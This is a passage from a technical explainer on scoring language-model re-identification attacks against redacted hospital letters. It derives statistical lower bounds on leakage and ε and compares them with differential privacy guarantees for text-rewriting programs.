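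Combining different facts into one score can also reverse a result. On the medical texts, a language model's rewrite leaked less than the neutral rewriting program's on the average of sex and occupation, but more on sex alone. The occupation score was hard to interpret because most of the occupations the earlier program had removed belonged to the clinician. The hospital avoids this by scoring each protected fact separately.

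### Answers about the wrong person

In the court judgments, the attacker's AUC for sex was .98 for the first person named in each judgment and .32 for everyone else. The model could read the text, but it used the first person's clues to answer about the others. Duong and colleagues compared its answers about the others with the first-named person's sex and found an AUC of .99. Pooling everyone gave an AUC of .53, which looks like random guessing and describes neither group.

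If redaction removes the clues about the first person, the AUC for the others may rise from .32 towards .5, the level of chance. A tester who reads a higher AUC as more leakage would wrongly conclude that redaction had exposed the others.

Part of the problem was that in 73 of the 244 cases, the phrase used in the question to identify a person, such as "the applicant", also fitted somebody else in the judgment. Unclear questions can also distort comparisons between methods. One method paraphrased whole texts and often deleted the mention of the patient, so the attacker received a vaguer question. When the attacker received the same question for every version, that method's lead over the rewriting program shrank from .054 to .024 and was no longer clear.

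The hospital uses the same wording every time it asks about "the patient" or "the patient's sister". A clerk compares each wrong answer with the other people in the letter. If the model names Farrow's sister when asked for the patient, the answer is wrong but still identifies the patient's family.

### Precision when most targets have no match

All 300 patients in the hospital's test have a letter among the 2,000, but a curious neighbour may look for someone who has none, in which case any letter the neighbour picks is wrong. Lermen and colleagues derive how this affects precision.

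Suppose an attacker tries M targets who have a match in the pool and N who do not, so that the share with a match is m = M ÷ (M + N). Three rates describe the attacker:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of the M targets that it matches correctly. This is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of the M targets for which it picks a wrong match.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of the N targets for which it picks anyone at all.

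The attacker makes M·TPR correct claims and M·FMR + N·FPIR wrong ones. Dividing the correct claims by all claims, and then dividing the top and bottom by M + N, gives

> precision = m·TPR ÷ (m·TPR + m·FMR + (1 − m)·FPIR)

Take an attacker with a TPR of .5, an FMR of .02 and an FPIR of .01, and let it try 10,000 targets.

| Targets with a match | Correct claims | Wrong claims, match existed | Wrong claims, no match | Precision |
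|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 200 | 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 90 | 82% |
| 1% | 50 | 2 | 99 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 5% |

The attacker behaves the same way in every row, and only the targets differ. If the neighbour picks a person at random from the 300,000 the hospital serves, the chance that this person has a letter in the release is 0.67%, and the precision is about 25%. That chance, m, is much larger for a neighbour who saw the ambulance collect Farrow.

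The formula requires all three rates, but the hospital cannot measure the FPIR with a test in which every patient has a letter. For the acquaintance, it can measure the FPIR by removing each patient's own letter from the pool and running the attack again on the other 1,999, so that the correct answer is always "don't know". This costs up to $1,200 at $4 a patient. For the stranger, it can use the 30 letters about invented patients.

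### Rare matches and very large pools

When matches are rare, an attacker can require more confidence before naming anyone. Lermen and colleagues measured this on split Reddit histories, using 5,000 targets with a match and 5,000 without, then calculated how the attack would perform if matches were rarer. They calculated that even with one match per 10,000 targets, recall would be about 9% at 90% precision.

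This figure is much less certain than it looks. To reach 90% precision when matches are so rare, the attacker must wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million targets without a match. The experiment had only 5,000 such targets, so the calculation requires that the attacker made no such mistakes. But an attacker with a true error rate of one in 5,000 would also make no mistakes in 5,000 attempts more than a third of the time, and its precision would be only about 4%. Lermen and colleagues note that the estimate varies widely when matches are rare. The experiment shows that a cautious attacker can keep some of its correct matches, but it cannot establish the attacker's precision when matches are this rare.

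Pool size also complicates scoring. In the LinkedIn experiment described earlier, recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 68% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27% | Extrapolated |

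The extrapolated values come from the line 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates), which Lermen and colleagues fitted to the measured values. On the Reddit histories, a similar line gives about 35% at one million candidates, a hundred times the largest pool they tested. They describe that extrapolation as coarse, with large margins of error. All these values assume that every target has a match.

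The slope, meaning how fast the attack's success rate falls as the pool of candidates grows, is more informative for the hospital than the percentages, which come from long forum histories. An attack that works on a shortlist of 1,000 people may still work on 300,000. The hospital should measure the slope on its own letters where it can, for example by running the acquaintance attack on pools of 200 and 2,000 people.

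### How to count "don't know"

When an attacker may decline to answer, the tester needs both recall, the share of all targets it identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are correct. Lermen and colleagues ran their web-searching agent on 25 academics with Reddit accounts. It named 13 correctly and five wrongly, and abstained on seven, so its recall was 52% and its precision 72%. On the career-advice users described earlier, it abstained on 26 of 36, and its recall was 25% and its precision 90%. Reporting only precision would make the second attack look more dangerous.

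For attributes, how declined answers are handled can more than double the measured effect of rewriting a text. Duong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reason briefly before answering. On the medical texts, it declined 2% of the time before the neutral rewriting and 22% afterwards. The rewriting reduced the average gain by .095 when they dropped the declined answers and by .250 when they set each one equal to the prior.

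Dropping declined answers makes the redaction look weaker, because it leaves mainly the texts in which the model still found a clue. Setting them equal to the prior assumes that the model could not have made a better guess, which may be wrong. In another test, GPT-4o-mini had to name the attribute in one word or answer "unknown", without a list of options. Even on the unedited texts, it named no value in 74% of cases. Yet when it had to choose between two options on the same collection, its AUC for sex was .89, so it could often infer an answer that it declined to give.

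The hospital can avoid much of this by asking the attacker first for its best guess with a probability, even if it is unsure, and then whether it would make the claim. The best guess shows what the letter reveals, and the claims show which people a cautious attacker would expose.

### Errors by the grader

Scoring also requires deciding whether an answer is right. A program can compare "Edwin Farrow" with the patient database, but it may reject "Ted Farrow, the organ builder". A language model can handle such variants and can judge whether "he has a problem with spirits" matches "alcohol addiction", but it also makes mistakes.

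Duong and colleagues had three OpenAI models read original court judgments and decide whom particular words described. Agreement between each pair of models was between .49 and .58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three agreed on only eight of the 40 words in one difficult group about occupations. In a separate task, three models judged how much content had survived editing, and two of them failed a control in which the text had not changed. Grading an attacker's guess at a name is easier than either task, but grading an inferred illness may not be.

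Grading errors matter most when the attack rarely succeeds. Let r be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. The share it accepts in total is a = s·r + f·(1 − r), and solving for r gives

> r = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, and accepts 15 of the 300 answers, or 5%. The true share of right answers is then (.05 − .03) ÷ (.95 − .03), or 2.2%, which is six or seven answers. More than half of the 15 accepted answers are therefore probably wrong. Having a clerk check all 15, which can be done in an afternoon, is better than relying on the formula. The clerk should also read a random sample of the rejected answers, because a grader that is too strict will miss real leaks.

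### Scoring rules for the hospital letters

The hospital writes its scoring rules before it opens the results.

| Question | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Can the stranger name the patient? | Right names, wrong names and "don't know", at the fixed confidence threshold | A random pick from 300,000, and the names given for 30 invented patients |
| Can the acquaintance find the patient's letter? | The same three counts | A random pick from 2,000, and a second run without the patient's letter |
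| Does the acquaintance learn of an addiction or mental illness? | Average gain, separately for patients with and without the condition | The model's answer from the clerk's notes alone |

A program grades the names and letters, and a language model from a third developer grades the illnesses. Clerks check every answer that either grader accepts and 50 of those it rejects. The clerks do not know whether an answer came from a real attack or from a run without the letter.

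The hospital also sets a rule for partial success. If the stranger answers Farrow's letter with two names, Farrow and the other organ builder in Ardmouth, the answer does not count as identifying him, because the threat model allows one name per person. The clerk instead records that the stranger narrowed the candidates from 300,000 people to two. Anyone who knows which of the two men was in hospital that November can then identify Farrow.

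## Turning attack success into a lower bound

Suppose the simulated stranger names 12 of the 300 sampled patients (4%), and the clerks confirm that all 12 names are correct. The hospital wants to know what this proves about the 2,000 letters and about attackers it has not tested.

### Why the best attacker does at least as well

Let X be the protected fact, here the patient's name, and let Y be everything the attacker sees, meaning the redacted letter and any side information. An attacker is a rule f that turns Y into a guess f(Y). For a letter drawn at random from the release, its success rate is

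> V(f) = probability that f(Y) = X

Let V* be the highest success rate that any rule can reach with the same Y. The tested attacker is one of these rules, so

> V* ≥ V(f)

This is true whether the attacker is a language model or a person with a phone book, and it doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker reached its answers.

When all candidates are equally likely beforehand, an attacker reaches V* by naming, for each text, the person most likely to have produced it. Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023) prove in *Measuring Re-identification Risk* that no other rule succeeds more often. If a letter fits both organ builders in Ardmouth equally well, even this rule is right only half the time. To calculate V*, the hospital would have to know everything an attacker might know. Carey and colleagues therefore prove upper bounds only for a "closed world", in which the analyst can list all the attacker's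 information. Their lower bounds do not need that assumption.

The argument also covers attackers with other goals. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a goal by a gain function g(w, x), the attacker's gain from guessing w when the truth is x. If the gain is 1 for the right name and 0 for any other, the average gain is the success rate above. A tester could also give half a point for a vague answer, or subtract points for a wrong name. In every case, the best attacker's average gain is at least as large as the tested attacker's.

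### Allowing for a lucky sample

V(f) is the success rate over the whole release, and the 300 letters may by chance include more than their share of easy ones. Privacy auditors usually allow for this with a Clopper–Pearson limit, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For x successes in n letters and an accepted error probability α, the lower limit L is the solution of

> Σ C(n, j) · L^j · (1 − L)^(n − j) = α, summed from j = x to j = n

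Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j letters from n. The left side is the probability of x or more successes if the true rate is L. With 12 successes in 300 letters and α = 5%, L is 2.32%. If the true rate were any lower, 12 or more successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that V* is at least 2.3%. This lower limit is valid for any sample size and errs on the cautious side, as *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) explains. The 95% means that if the hospital repeatedly drew new samples and recalculated the limit, it would exceed V* in at most 5% of them.

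The formula assumes the letters are drawn from an unlimited supply, but the 300 tested are 15% of the 2,000. Counting the ways to draw 300 letters from 2,000 gives a lower bound of 49 identifiable patients, compared with about 46 from the formula. Twelve of the 49 are in the sample, so at least 37 are among the 1,700 patients whose letters nobody has tested, and withholding the 12 letters would not protect them. The most likely total is 80, which is 4% of 2,000.

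### From success rate to leakage

Leakage is the improvement over the prior. Let V₀ be the best success rate that anyone can reach without the letter. In quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much a system's output reveals about its secret input, researchers use either the difference V* − V₀ or the ratio V* ÷ V₀. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, study both. Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives leakage in bits, a measure that Romanelli and Palamidessi trace to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith:

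> leakage = log₂(V* ÷ V₀)

For the stranger, V₀ is 1 in 300,000 and V* is at least 2.32%. The ratio is at least 6,970, so the leakage is at least 12.8 of the 18.2 bits needed to pick out one person.

The result is a lower bound only if V₀ is at least as high as the accuracy an attacker could reach without the letters. Suppose a model is right about addiction for 88% of patients without the letters and for 93% with them. Always answering "no addiction" would be right for 95%, so the model's gain of five percentage points may overstate the leakage. The hospital should therefore compare the attack with the best guess it can find that doesn't use the letters, as well as with the model's own.

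The same problem is milder for names. If some people go to hospital ten times as often as the average person, an attacker without the letter could guess one of them. V₀ would then be 10 in 300,000, and the bound would fall by 3.3 bits to 9.4.

### Leakage from the attacker's probabilities

If the attacker gives a probability for each possible answer, testers can compute another bound using Shannon entropy. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about the fact, in bits, before anyone reads the text, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Leakage on this measure is the difference between them, the mutual information I(X;Y).

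Let p(x|y) be the true probability of fact x given text y, and q(x|y) the probability the attacker states. The attacker's log loss is the average of −log₂ q for the true answer. It splits into two parts:

> average log loss = H(X|Y) + average of Σ p(x|Y) · log₂(p(x|Y) ÷ q(x|Y))

The sum runs over all possible facts x. It is zero if the attacker's probabilities are exactly right, and positive otherwise. The log loss is therefore at least H(X|Y), which gives

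> I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − average log loss

*A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) connects Shannon entropy with gain functions by treating it as the case where the attacker's guess is a probability distribution.

Of the 300 patients, 15 (5%) have an addiction, so the entropy of whether a patient has one is 0.286 bits. Suppose the attacker gives a 90% probability of addiction to 12 patients, ten of whom have one, and 3% to everyone else. Its average log loss is 0.153 bits, so the letters leak at least 0.286 − 0.153 = 0.133 bits per patient, or nearly half of the uncertainty.

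Sampling error removes most of this bound. A few patients account for most of the log loss, so another sample could easily give a different average. Romanelli and Palamidessi limit the error of an average score using the score's range and variance. If the hospital keeps the attacker's probabilities between 1% and 99%, a one-sided limit of this kind removes about 0.12 bits and leaves 0.01. Even that result assumes the sample variance and the 5% rate are exact. With only 300 letters, the hospital will usually prove more leakage by counting the attacker's correct answers.

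This bound can also miss a leak completely. In Duong and colleagues' sex-swapping experiment, for example, the log loss was so high that the bound is far below zero, even though a reader can undo the swap. If the attacker is confidently wrong in this way on the practice letters, the hospital can reverse its answers before the real test. The bound still applies, because an attacker with a fixed correction is still an attacker.

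### Bounding ε for randomised releases

Some programs rewrite each letter with random changes and come with a differential privacy guarantee. Its strength is given by ε, where a smaller number is stronger, and by δ, a small allowance for failure. For any two inputs a and b that the guarantee covers, and any set S of possible outputs, a program M with this guarantee satisfies

> P(M(a) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(b) is in S) + δ

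Suppose an attacker reads the output and answers either "a" or "b". Let S be all the outputs for which it answers "a". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, TPR, which here means how often the attacker recognises a. The probability on the right is the false positive rate, FPR, which is how often it says "a" when the input was b. Substituting these and solving for ε gives

> ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

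The same steps work for the answer "b". *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) calculates both bounds and keeps the larger.

If a coin decides between a and b, the tester can also use the overall share of right answers, p. With δ = 0, the definition requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, and for the answer "b" it requires 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR). Adding these puts twice the share of right answers on the left and e^ε times twice the share of wrong ones on the right, so

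> ε ≥ ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Li and colleagues prove a version for k equally likely candidates:

> ε ≥ ln((k − 1) · (p − δ) ÷ (1 − p))

The factor k − 1 accounts for the prior. With two candidates, an attack that is right half the time proves nothing about ε, because random guessing would do as well. With 20 candidates and δ = 0, the same accuracy proves that ε is at least ln 19, or about 2.9.

These bounds come from work on auditing machine learning. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) trained models repeatedly with and without planted records, counted how often an attacker could tell the difference, and applied exact confidence limits to both counts. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) uses the same limits and also covers methods that often give a higher bound from the same data. Some of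 these methods produce Bayesian credible intervals, which have a different meaning from confidence limits, so the two are not directly comparable.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a training algorithm by training 100,000 image models on a standard dataset and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified the image as present in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. The raw rates give an ε of 3.34. With exact confidence limits, the TPR is at least 4.491% and the FPR at most 0.274%, so ε is above 2.79, compared with the 0.21 claimed by the algorithm's developers.

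This attacker recognised fewer than 5% of the models that were trained on the image. Over both groups it was right 52.4% of the time, which would give an ε of only 0.1 under the formula for p. The attack's actual lower bound is much higher because its positive claims were rarely wrong.

Without confidence limits, a single lucky guess can greatly inflate the lower bound on ε. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an attacker that makes one correct claim and no false ones. Its measured FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. With 100 trials of each kind, exact confidence limits would put the TPR at 0.025% or more and the FPR at 3.6% or less, which gives no positive lower bound on ε.

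### How high a perfect score can reach

Even if the attacker is right in every trial, a finite test cannot show that ε is unlimited, because the attacker might be wrong in further trials. If all n two-way choices are right, the equation for L, the lower limit on the attacker's accuracy, simplifies to L^n = 0.05.

| Choices, all of them right | 95% lower limit on p | Largest ε the test can show |
|---|---|---|
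| 100 | 97.05% | 3.5 |
| 300 | 99.01% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 8.1 |

Running ten times as many trials raises the ceiling by only 2.3. Jagielski and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 4.54 for 500 perfect trials of each kind at 99% confidence. If a hospital gets an ε of 3.5 from 100 perfect answers, it should report that the test reached its ceiling, because the true ε could be far higher.

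Collecting enough trials is easy when a program rewrites each letter separately. It takes much more computation when all the letters go into one output, such as a model trained on all 2,000 to write artificial letters, because each trial then requires training the model again. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to collect the trials in one run. They flip a coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it, train once, and have the attacker guess the coin flips. The attacker may skip some records, but the number of guesses is set in advance.

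The guesses are not independent, because they all depend on the same model. Steinke and colleagues prove that, apart from a small term for δ, the chance of reaching any given number of right guesses is still no higher than if the guesses were independent and each right with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), so the tester can use the same limits as before. In one experiment they obtained a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, where the privacy proof allowed an ε of up to 4. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run bound is not tight in general, so it can remain below the true ε however well the tester tunes the audit.

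### Choosing the best of several attackers

A tester who tries many attackers and reports the most successful one is partly reporting luck. Suppose ten attackers each have a true success rate of 2%. On average each names six of the 300 patients, but if their results are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one names 11 or more. The 95% lower limit for 11 successes is above 2%, so about a third of the time, instead of at most 5%, the tester would claim a higher success rate than any of the attackers has. Attackers that read the same letters tend to succeed on the same ones, so the real error rate would be smaller, by an unknown amount.

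One remedy is to divide the accepted error among all the attackers.

| Attackers compared | Error allowed for each | Lower limit for 12 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.32% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.08% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.66% |

The correction costs little here, even for ten attackers. It must include those that the tester tried on the 300 letters and then abandoned.

Confidence thresholds need the same treatment, because each threshold defines a different attacker. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) picks K thresholds on separate data, then divides the accepted error by 2K to cover two error rates at each threshold. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) also corrects its limits so that they all hold at once.

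The other remedy is to choose the attack on one set of data and test it on another. Tramèr and colleagues picked their image and threshold in preliminary experiments, then discarded those models and trained new ones for the audit. The hospital likewise chooses its attack using its 40 practice letters and tests it on different letters. Its two models also count as one attacker, because the hospital decided in advance to accept the name that most runs agree on.

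### Adding up successes

Suppose one model names 12 patients correctly and the other names nine, and together they correctly name 17 different patients out of 300. The combined rate, 5.7%, is the success rate of an attacker who may give two names per letter rather than one. In the terms used by Romanelli and Palamidessi, the guess is a set of names, and the attacker gains 1 if the set contains the right name.

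An attacker who picks one of the two models' answers at random for each letter keeps at least half of the 17 on average. That is 8.5, fewer than the better model found alone. A rule can do better. For example, if one model names someone and the other answers "don't know", the attacker can take the name, and this still counts as one guess. The hospital may use such a rule if it fixes the rule before seeing the true answers.

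The same caution applies to Wen and Li's finding that 62% of the people in their interviews were identified by at least one set-up. That is the success rate of an attacker who gets as many guesses as there were set-ups. It may still describe a real threat if wrong guesses are easy to check, as when a stalker with two names can telephone both men. The prior also has to allow for the extra guesses. For example, ten random picks from 2,000 letters include the right one 0.5% of the time.

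### Mistakes that make the bound false

A poor prompt, a refusal or a small budget reduces the lower bound but does not make it wrong. The dangerous mistakes add successes a real attacker would not have had, which can make the bound too high.

Wrong labels are the simplest case. If two of the 12 names counted as successes are wrong, ten remain and the lower bound falls from 2.3% to 1.8%. If the grader instead rejected a correct name, the reported bound would be lower than necessary but still valid.

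If Edwin Farrow's original letter was in the model's training data, Y includes that letter, and the bound holds only for attackers who have read it.

The bound also covers only letters like those in the sample. If the clerks redact the letters further after the test, the bound no longer applies, and the hospital has to run the attack again on the new versions.

Tuning the prompt on the test letters also invalidates the bound. Dividing the accepted error by the number of prompts does not correct this, because nobody can count all the prompts the author might have written after reading different letters.

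### The average patient and the worst-placed one

The 2.3% is an average over all patients, and very different releases can have the same average. *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a university lecture, compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. One always reveals all but the last three bits. The other reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing the rest of the time. Both leak 61 bits by the measure based on V*. An attacker who is allowed eight guesses prefers the first program, and one who is penalized for wrong guesses prefers the second.

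The stranger's 12.8 bits are just as ambiguous. They could mean that every letter narrows the candidates to 43 people, or that one letter in 43 identifies its patient and the others reveal nothing. The hospital's results look more like the second case, since the attacker named 12 people with enough confidence to pass its threshold, so telling Farrow that the average risk is a few per cent would badly mislead him.

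To bound the risk to Farrow himself, the hospital can repeat the attack on his letter. It needs new runs because it chose him after the earlier attack succeeded. If 18 of 20 new runs name him, the exact lower confidence limit is 72%. The most exposed patient in the release is at least as exposed as Farrow, so 72% is also a lower bound for the worst case. The worst-case bound doesn't require a random sample, so the hospital may also attack whichever of the 1,700 other letters look riskiest, provided it keeps those results out of the average.

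A single success could be luck. If the stranger picked names at random for all 300 letters, the chance of getting at least one right would be 0.1%. The acquaintance chooses among only 2,000 letters, so 300 random picks would include at least one right answer 14% of the time, and two or more 1% of the time. One correct answer from the acquaintance is therefore weak evidence until new runs confirm it.

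The hospital can also set a lower limit for a small group. If the attacker identifies ten of the 15 patients with an addiction, the lower limit on its success rate for that group is 42%. The attacker also wrongly claims that two of the other 285 patients have an addiction. If each limit is allowed a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the attacker identifies at least 38% of the patients with an addiction and makes the claim wrongly about at most 2.5% of the others. It is therefore at least 15 times as likely to claim that a patient has an addiction when this is true as when it is false.

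For a randomised release, ε is a worst-case number because the definition has to hold for every pair of inputs, so one pair that the attacker can easily tell apart is enough to give a lower bound. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images before choosing one. Jagielski and colleagues designed records to leave a strong trace and got bounds about ten times as high as earlier methods. A tester may also average over many ordinary pairs, since the share of right answers for each pair has to stay below e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), but this bound is usually weaker. If the hospital tries a rewriting program, it should pair Farrow's letter with one about a routine birth before it pairs two letters about broken hips.

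## Comparing attack results with formal guarantees

The stranger can name at least 2.3% of the patients. A better attacker might name more, and the hospital can't find out how many more by running further attacks. A limit that holds for every attacker has to come from a proof, such as one of differential privacy.

### What differential privacy means for a text

As in the bounds on ε above, a program M has this guarantee if, for any set S of outputs, the probability that M's output falls in S for an input x is at most e^ε times the probability for an input y, plus δ. The strength of the guarantee depends on which pairs of inputs it covers. Under local differential privacy, x and y can be any two texts, so M must be almost as likely to produce a given rewrite from a letter about a routine birth as from Farrow's letter. Under central differential privacy, x and y are whole collections that differ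 in one person's record, and M turns a collection into one output, such as a table of counts or a model that writes artificial letters. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) also describes metric differential privacy, which multiplies ε by the distance between x and y. This makes similar inputs hard to tell apart but may leave very different ones easy to distinguish.

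The formula that turned attack success into a bound on ε also gives the maximum attack success for a given ε. With k equally likely candidates and δ = 0, an attacker's chance of picking the right one is at most e^ε ÷ (e^ε + k − 1).

| ε | 2 candidates | 2,000 candidates | 300,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.14% | 0.0009% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.0% | 0.007% |
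| 5 | 99.3% | 6.9% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 60% | 1.0% |
| 13 | 99.9998% | 99.6% | 60% |

The same limits apply to researchers, because the data analyst and the adversary are the same party (Dwork, 2011). Suppose a researcher reads one letter rewritten with a local ε of 1 and has to decide whether the original was about a broken hip or a birth. If both are equally likely, the researcher will be right at most 73% of the time. Thousands of such letters could still give a good estimate of the share of broken hips, because the random errors largely average out.

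### What the proof covers that a test cannot

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a data holder's promise to a person that taking part in a study will not affect them, "no matter what other studies, data sets, or information sources, are available".

The definition limits the probabilities of the outputs without referring to an attacker, so it holds whatever the attacker already knows, and even against unlimited computing power or language models that nobody has built yet. With δ = 0, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds of x against y by at most e^ε. Farrow's colleague may already be nearly certain that Farrow drinks, and the guarantee limits only what the release adds to that.

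Nobody can weaken a differential privacy guarantee by processing the output. If an attacker feeds a rewritten letter to a language model, the model's answer has the same ε as the letter. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this as a property of the definition, along with composition and group privacy. Composition means the ε values of separate releases about the same people add up. Group privacy means the protection weakens in a known way when several records concern one person. With δ = 0, a person described in three letters has a guarantee of 3ε.

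Redaction has no such rule for repeated releases. If the hospital published the letters once with towns but no jobs, and a year later with jobs but no towns, an attacker could match the two versions by their remaining words and recover both the towns and the jobs. Even totals can leak this way. In Dwork and Roth's example, a database reports how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. The difference reveals whether X has the trait.

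### Why redacted letters have no ε

Compare Farrow's letter with an otherwise identical one in which he paints houses. The hospital's clerks leave jobs in, so the two redacted letters differ. Let S contain only the redacted letter about the organ builder. The clerks produce it with probability 1 from the first original and with probability 0 from the second. The definition then requires

> 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

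If a fixed redaction rule leaves in place a word on which two originals differ, it cannot satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1, which would permit a complete failure every time. A rule that blacks out everything has an ε of 0, but the resulting text is useless.

Even if a language model paraphrases a letter differently each time, ε is still infinite when some paraphrase can come only from Farrow's letter. A program with a formal guarantee has to limit how much the input can affect the probability of any output. DP-Prompt, for example, caps the scores that a language model gives to possible next words, then picks a word at random according to the capped scores.

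A method without a finite ε can still make re-identification rare. Carey and colleagues prove both halves of this relationship. In one direction, local differential privacy is sufficient for low re-identification risk. If an attacker tries to name a person drawn at random from n people, and the release has m possible outputs, the success rate is at most

> (e^ε + min(n, m) · δ) ÷ n

With δ = 0, this is close to the limits in the table if e^ε is much smaller than n. The formula also shows how small δ has to be. For 300,000 people and a δ of one in 100,000, the δ term can be as large as 3, which is more than e^ε contributes at ε = 1.

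A method can keep the risk of re-identification low without satisfying local differential privacy. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a method releases only a 1 or a 2 for each person. The first person always gets a 1, the last always gets a 2, and the chance of a 2 rises evenly for the people in between. Because a 2 is impossible for the first person and certain for the last, the method fails the definition unless δ is 1. Yet an attacker who knows all these probabilities has at most a 2/n chance of correctly identifying a random person among n people. For 2,000 people, that is 0.1%.

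The lack of an ε therefore does not prove that the hospital's letters are dangerous. But the hospital cannot show that they are safe by listing every possible output, because free text has far too many. The hospital's own attack has also already shown that some patients can be named.

### What a guarantee leaves open

A stated ε means little unless the reader knows what unit it protects. Many rewriting programs replace one word at a time and state ε per word. By composition, the total ε for a text of n words is n times that value. Farrow's original letter has 75 words, so an ε of 3 per word becomes 225 for the whole letter, and the permitted factor is e^225, a number with 98 digits.

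Such totals are common in research. Meisenbacher and colleagues took typical per-word values from earlier work and multiplied them by the average length of the texts in three collections. The totals ranged from 7 for short emails with the strictest setting to 6,098 for blog posts with the loosest. They also point out that replacing a text word by word preserves its length, which can itself reveal information.

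A proof also applies only to a program that does what the proof assumes. To choose the amount of noise, a developer has to know the sensitivity, which is how much a change of input can alter the quantity receiving the noise. If the developer underestimates the sensitivity, the program adds too little noise, and readers of its output cannot tell. In 2021 Habernal found an error in the sensitivity calculation of ADePT, an early text-rewriting program.

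Differential privacy does not cover some harms, even when it works as intended. Dwork and Roth describe a smoker whose insurer learns from a medical study that smoking causes cancer. His premiums may rise, but they would rise just as much if he had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not count this as a leak of his information. Likewise, no choice of ε is meant to prevent an insurer from learning from the hospital's letters that organ builders often drink.

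### Six programs with the same stated ε

Li and colleagues measured how much a program's unit and design matter. They ran six rewriting programs, with stated ε values from 0.1 to 2,500, on flight enquiries, film reviews, voice commands and customer reviews, except that DP-ST ran only on the customer reviews.

ADePT and DP-BART turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers, add noise, and decode the result into a new sentence. DP-Paraphrase, DP-Prompt and DP-MLM choose words one at a time. DP-ST breaks a text into short statements of who did what, replaces them with similar statements from public text, and has a language model turn those into a new text. At an ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned a customer review almost word for word, including the reviewer's plea not to share their name. ADePT turned the same review into unrelated words, beginning "sues run barcelona because now provided 80".

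For each measurement, the attacker saw 10,000 rewrites and chose which of two candidate texts was the original of each. In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small language model. A second attacker compared embeddings. With 10,000 trials and the confidence level that Li and colleagues chose, even a perfect score could show an ε of only about 7.54.

ADePT and DP-BART had measured values close to zero throughout. The word-by-word programs had much higher values at the same stated ε, and DP-ST fell in between. This is partly because the stated ε applies to a whole sentence for ADePT and DP-BART but to a single word for the other three. However, when Li and colleagues converted the per-word values to per-sentence values for the flight enquiries, the ranking of the programs stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they made the attacker's task harder by choosing more similar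 candidates.

The near-zero values could mislead a hospital. Li and colleagues also attacked ADePT and DP-BART one step earlier, by comparing the lists of numbers before and after the noise was added. At high stated ε, both programs scored close to the maximum the test can measure. The noisy numbers still identified the source, but the decoder lost that information when it wrote the sentence. DP-BART's text even became harder to trace when its stated ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, which Li and colleagues attribute to the decoder falling back on memorised phrases. DP-Paraphrase leaked about the same amount at every setting because its language model made little use of the input.

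In these cases the measured value is low because the program writes poor text. A better decoder could restore the leak without changing the stated ε. A better attacker might also find more in the existing text, since neither attacker calculated how likely each candidate was to produce the rewrite.

### Between the measured floor and the proved ceiling

An attack gives a lower bound on ε, and a proof gives an upper bound. If both are correct and concern the same privacy unit, the true ε lies between them.

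Suppose the hospital tries a program with a proved local ε of 10 per letter. An attacker chooses between two candidate originals for each of 300 rewrites and is right 270 times. The 95% lower limit on its success rate is 86.7%, which implies that ε is at least 1.9, so the true value is between 1.9 and 10. The best possible attacker for such choices might be right anywhere from about 87% of the time to nearly always. That range is too wide to conclude much about the program's privacy, though a stronger attack could raise the lower bound on ε and a more careful proof could reduce the upper bound.

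For the programs in the audit by Li and colleagues, the gap between the stated and measured ε can be very large. A stated ε of 1,000 is compatible with a measured ε of 7.5, and no test of that size could have disproved the stated value.

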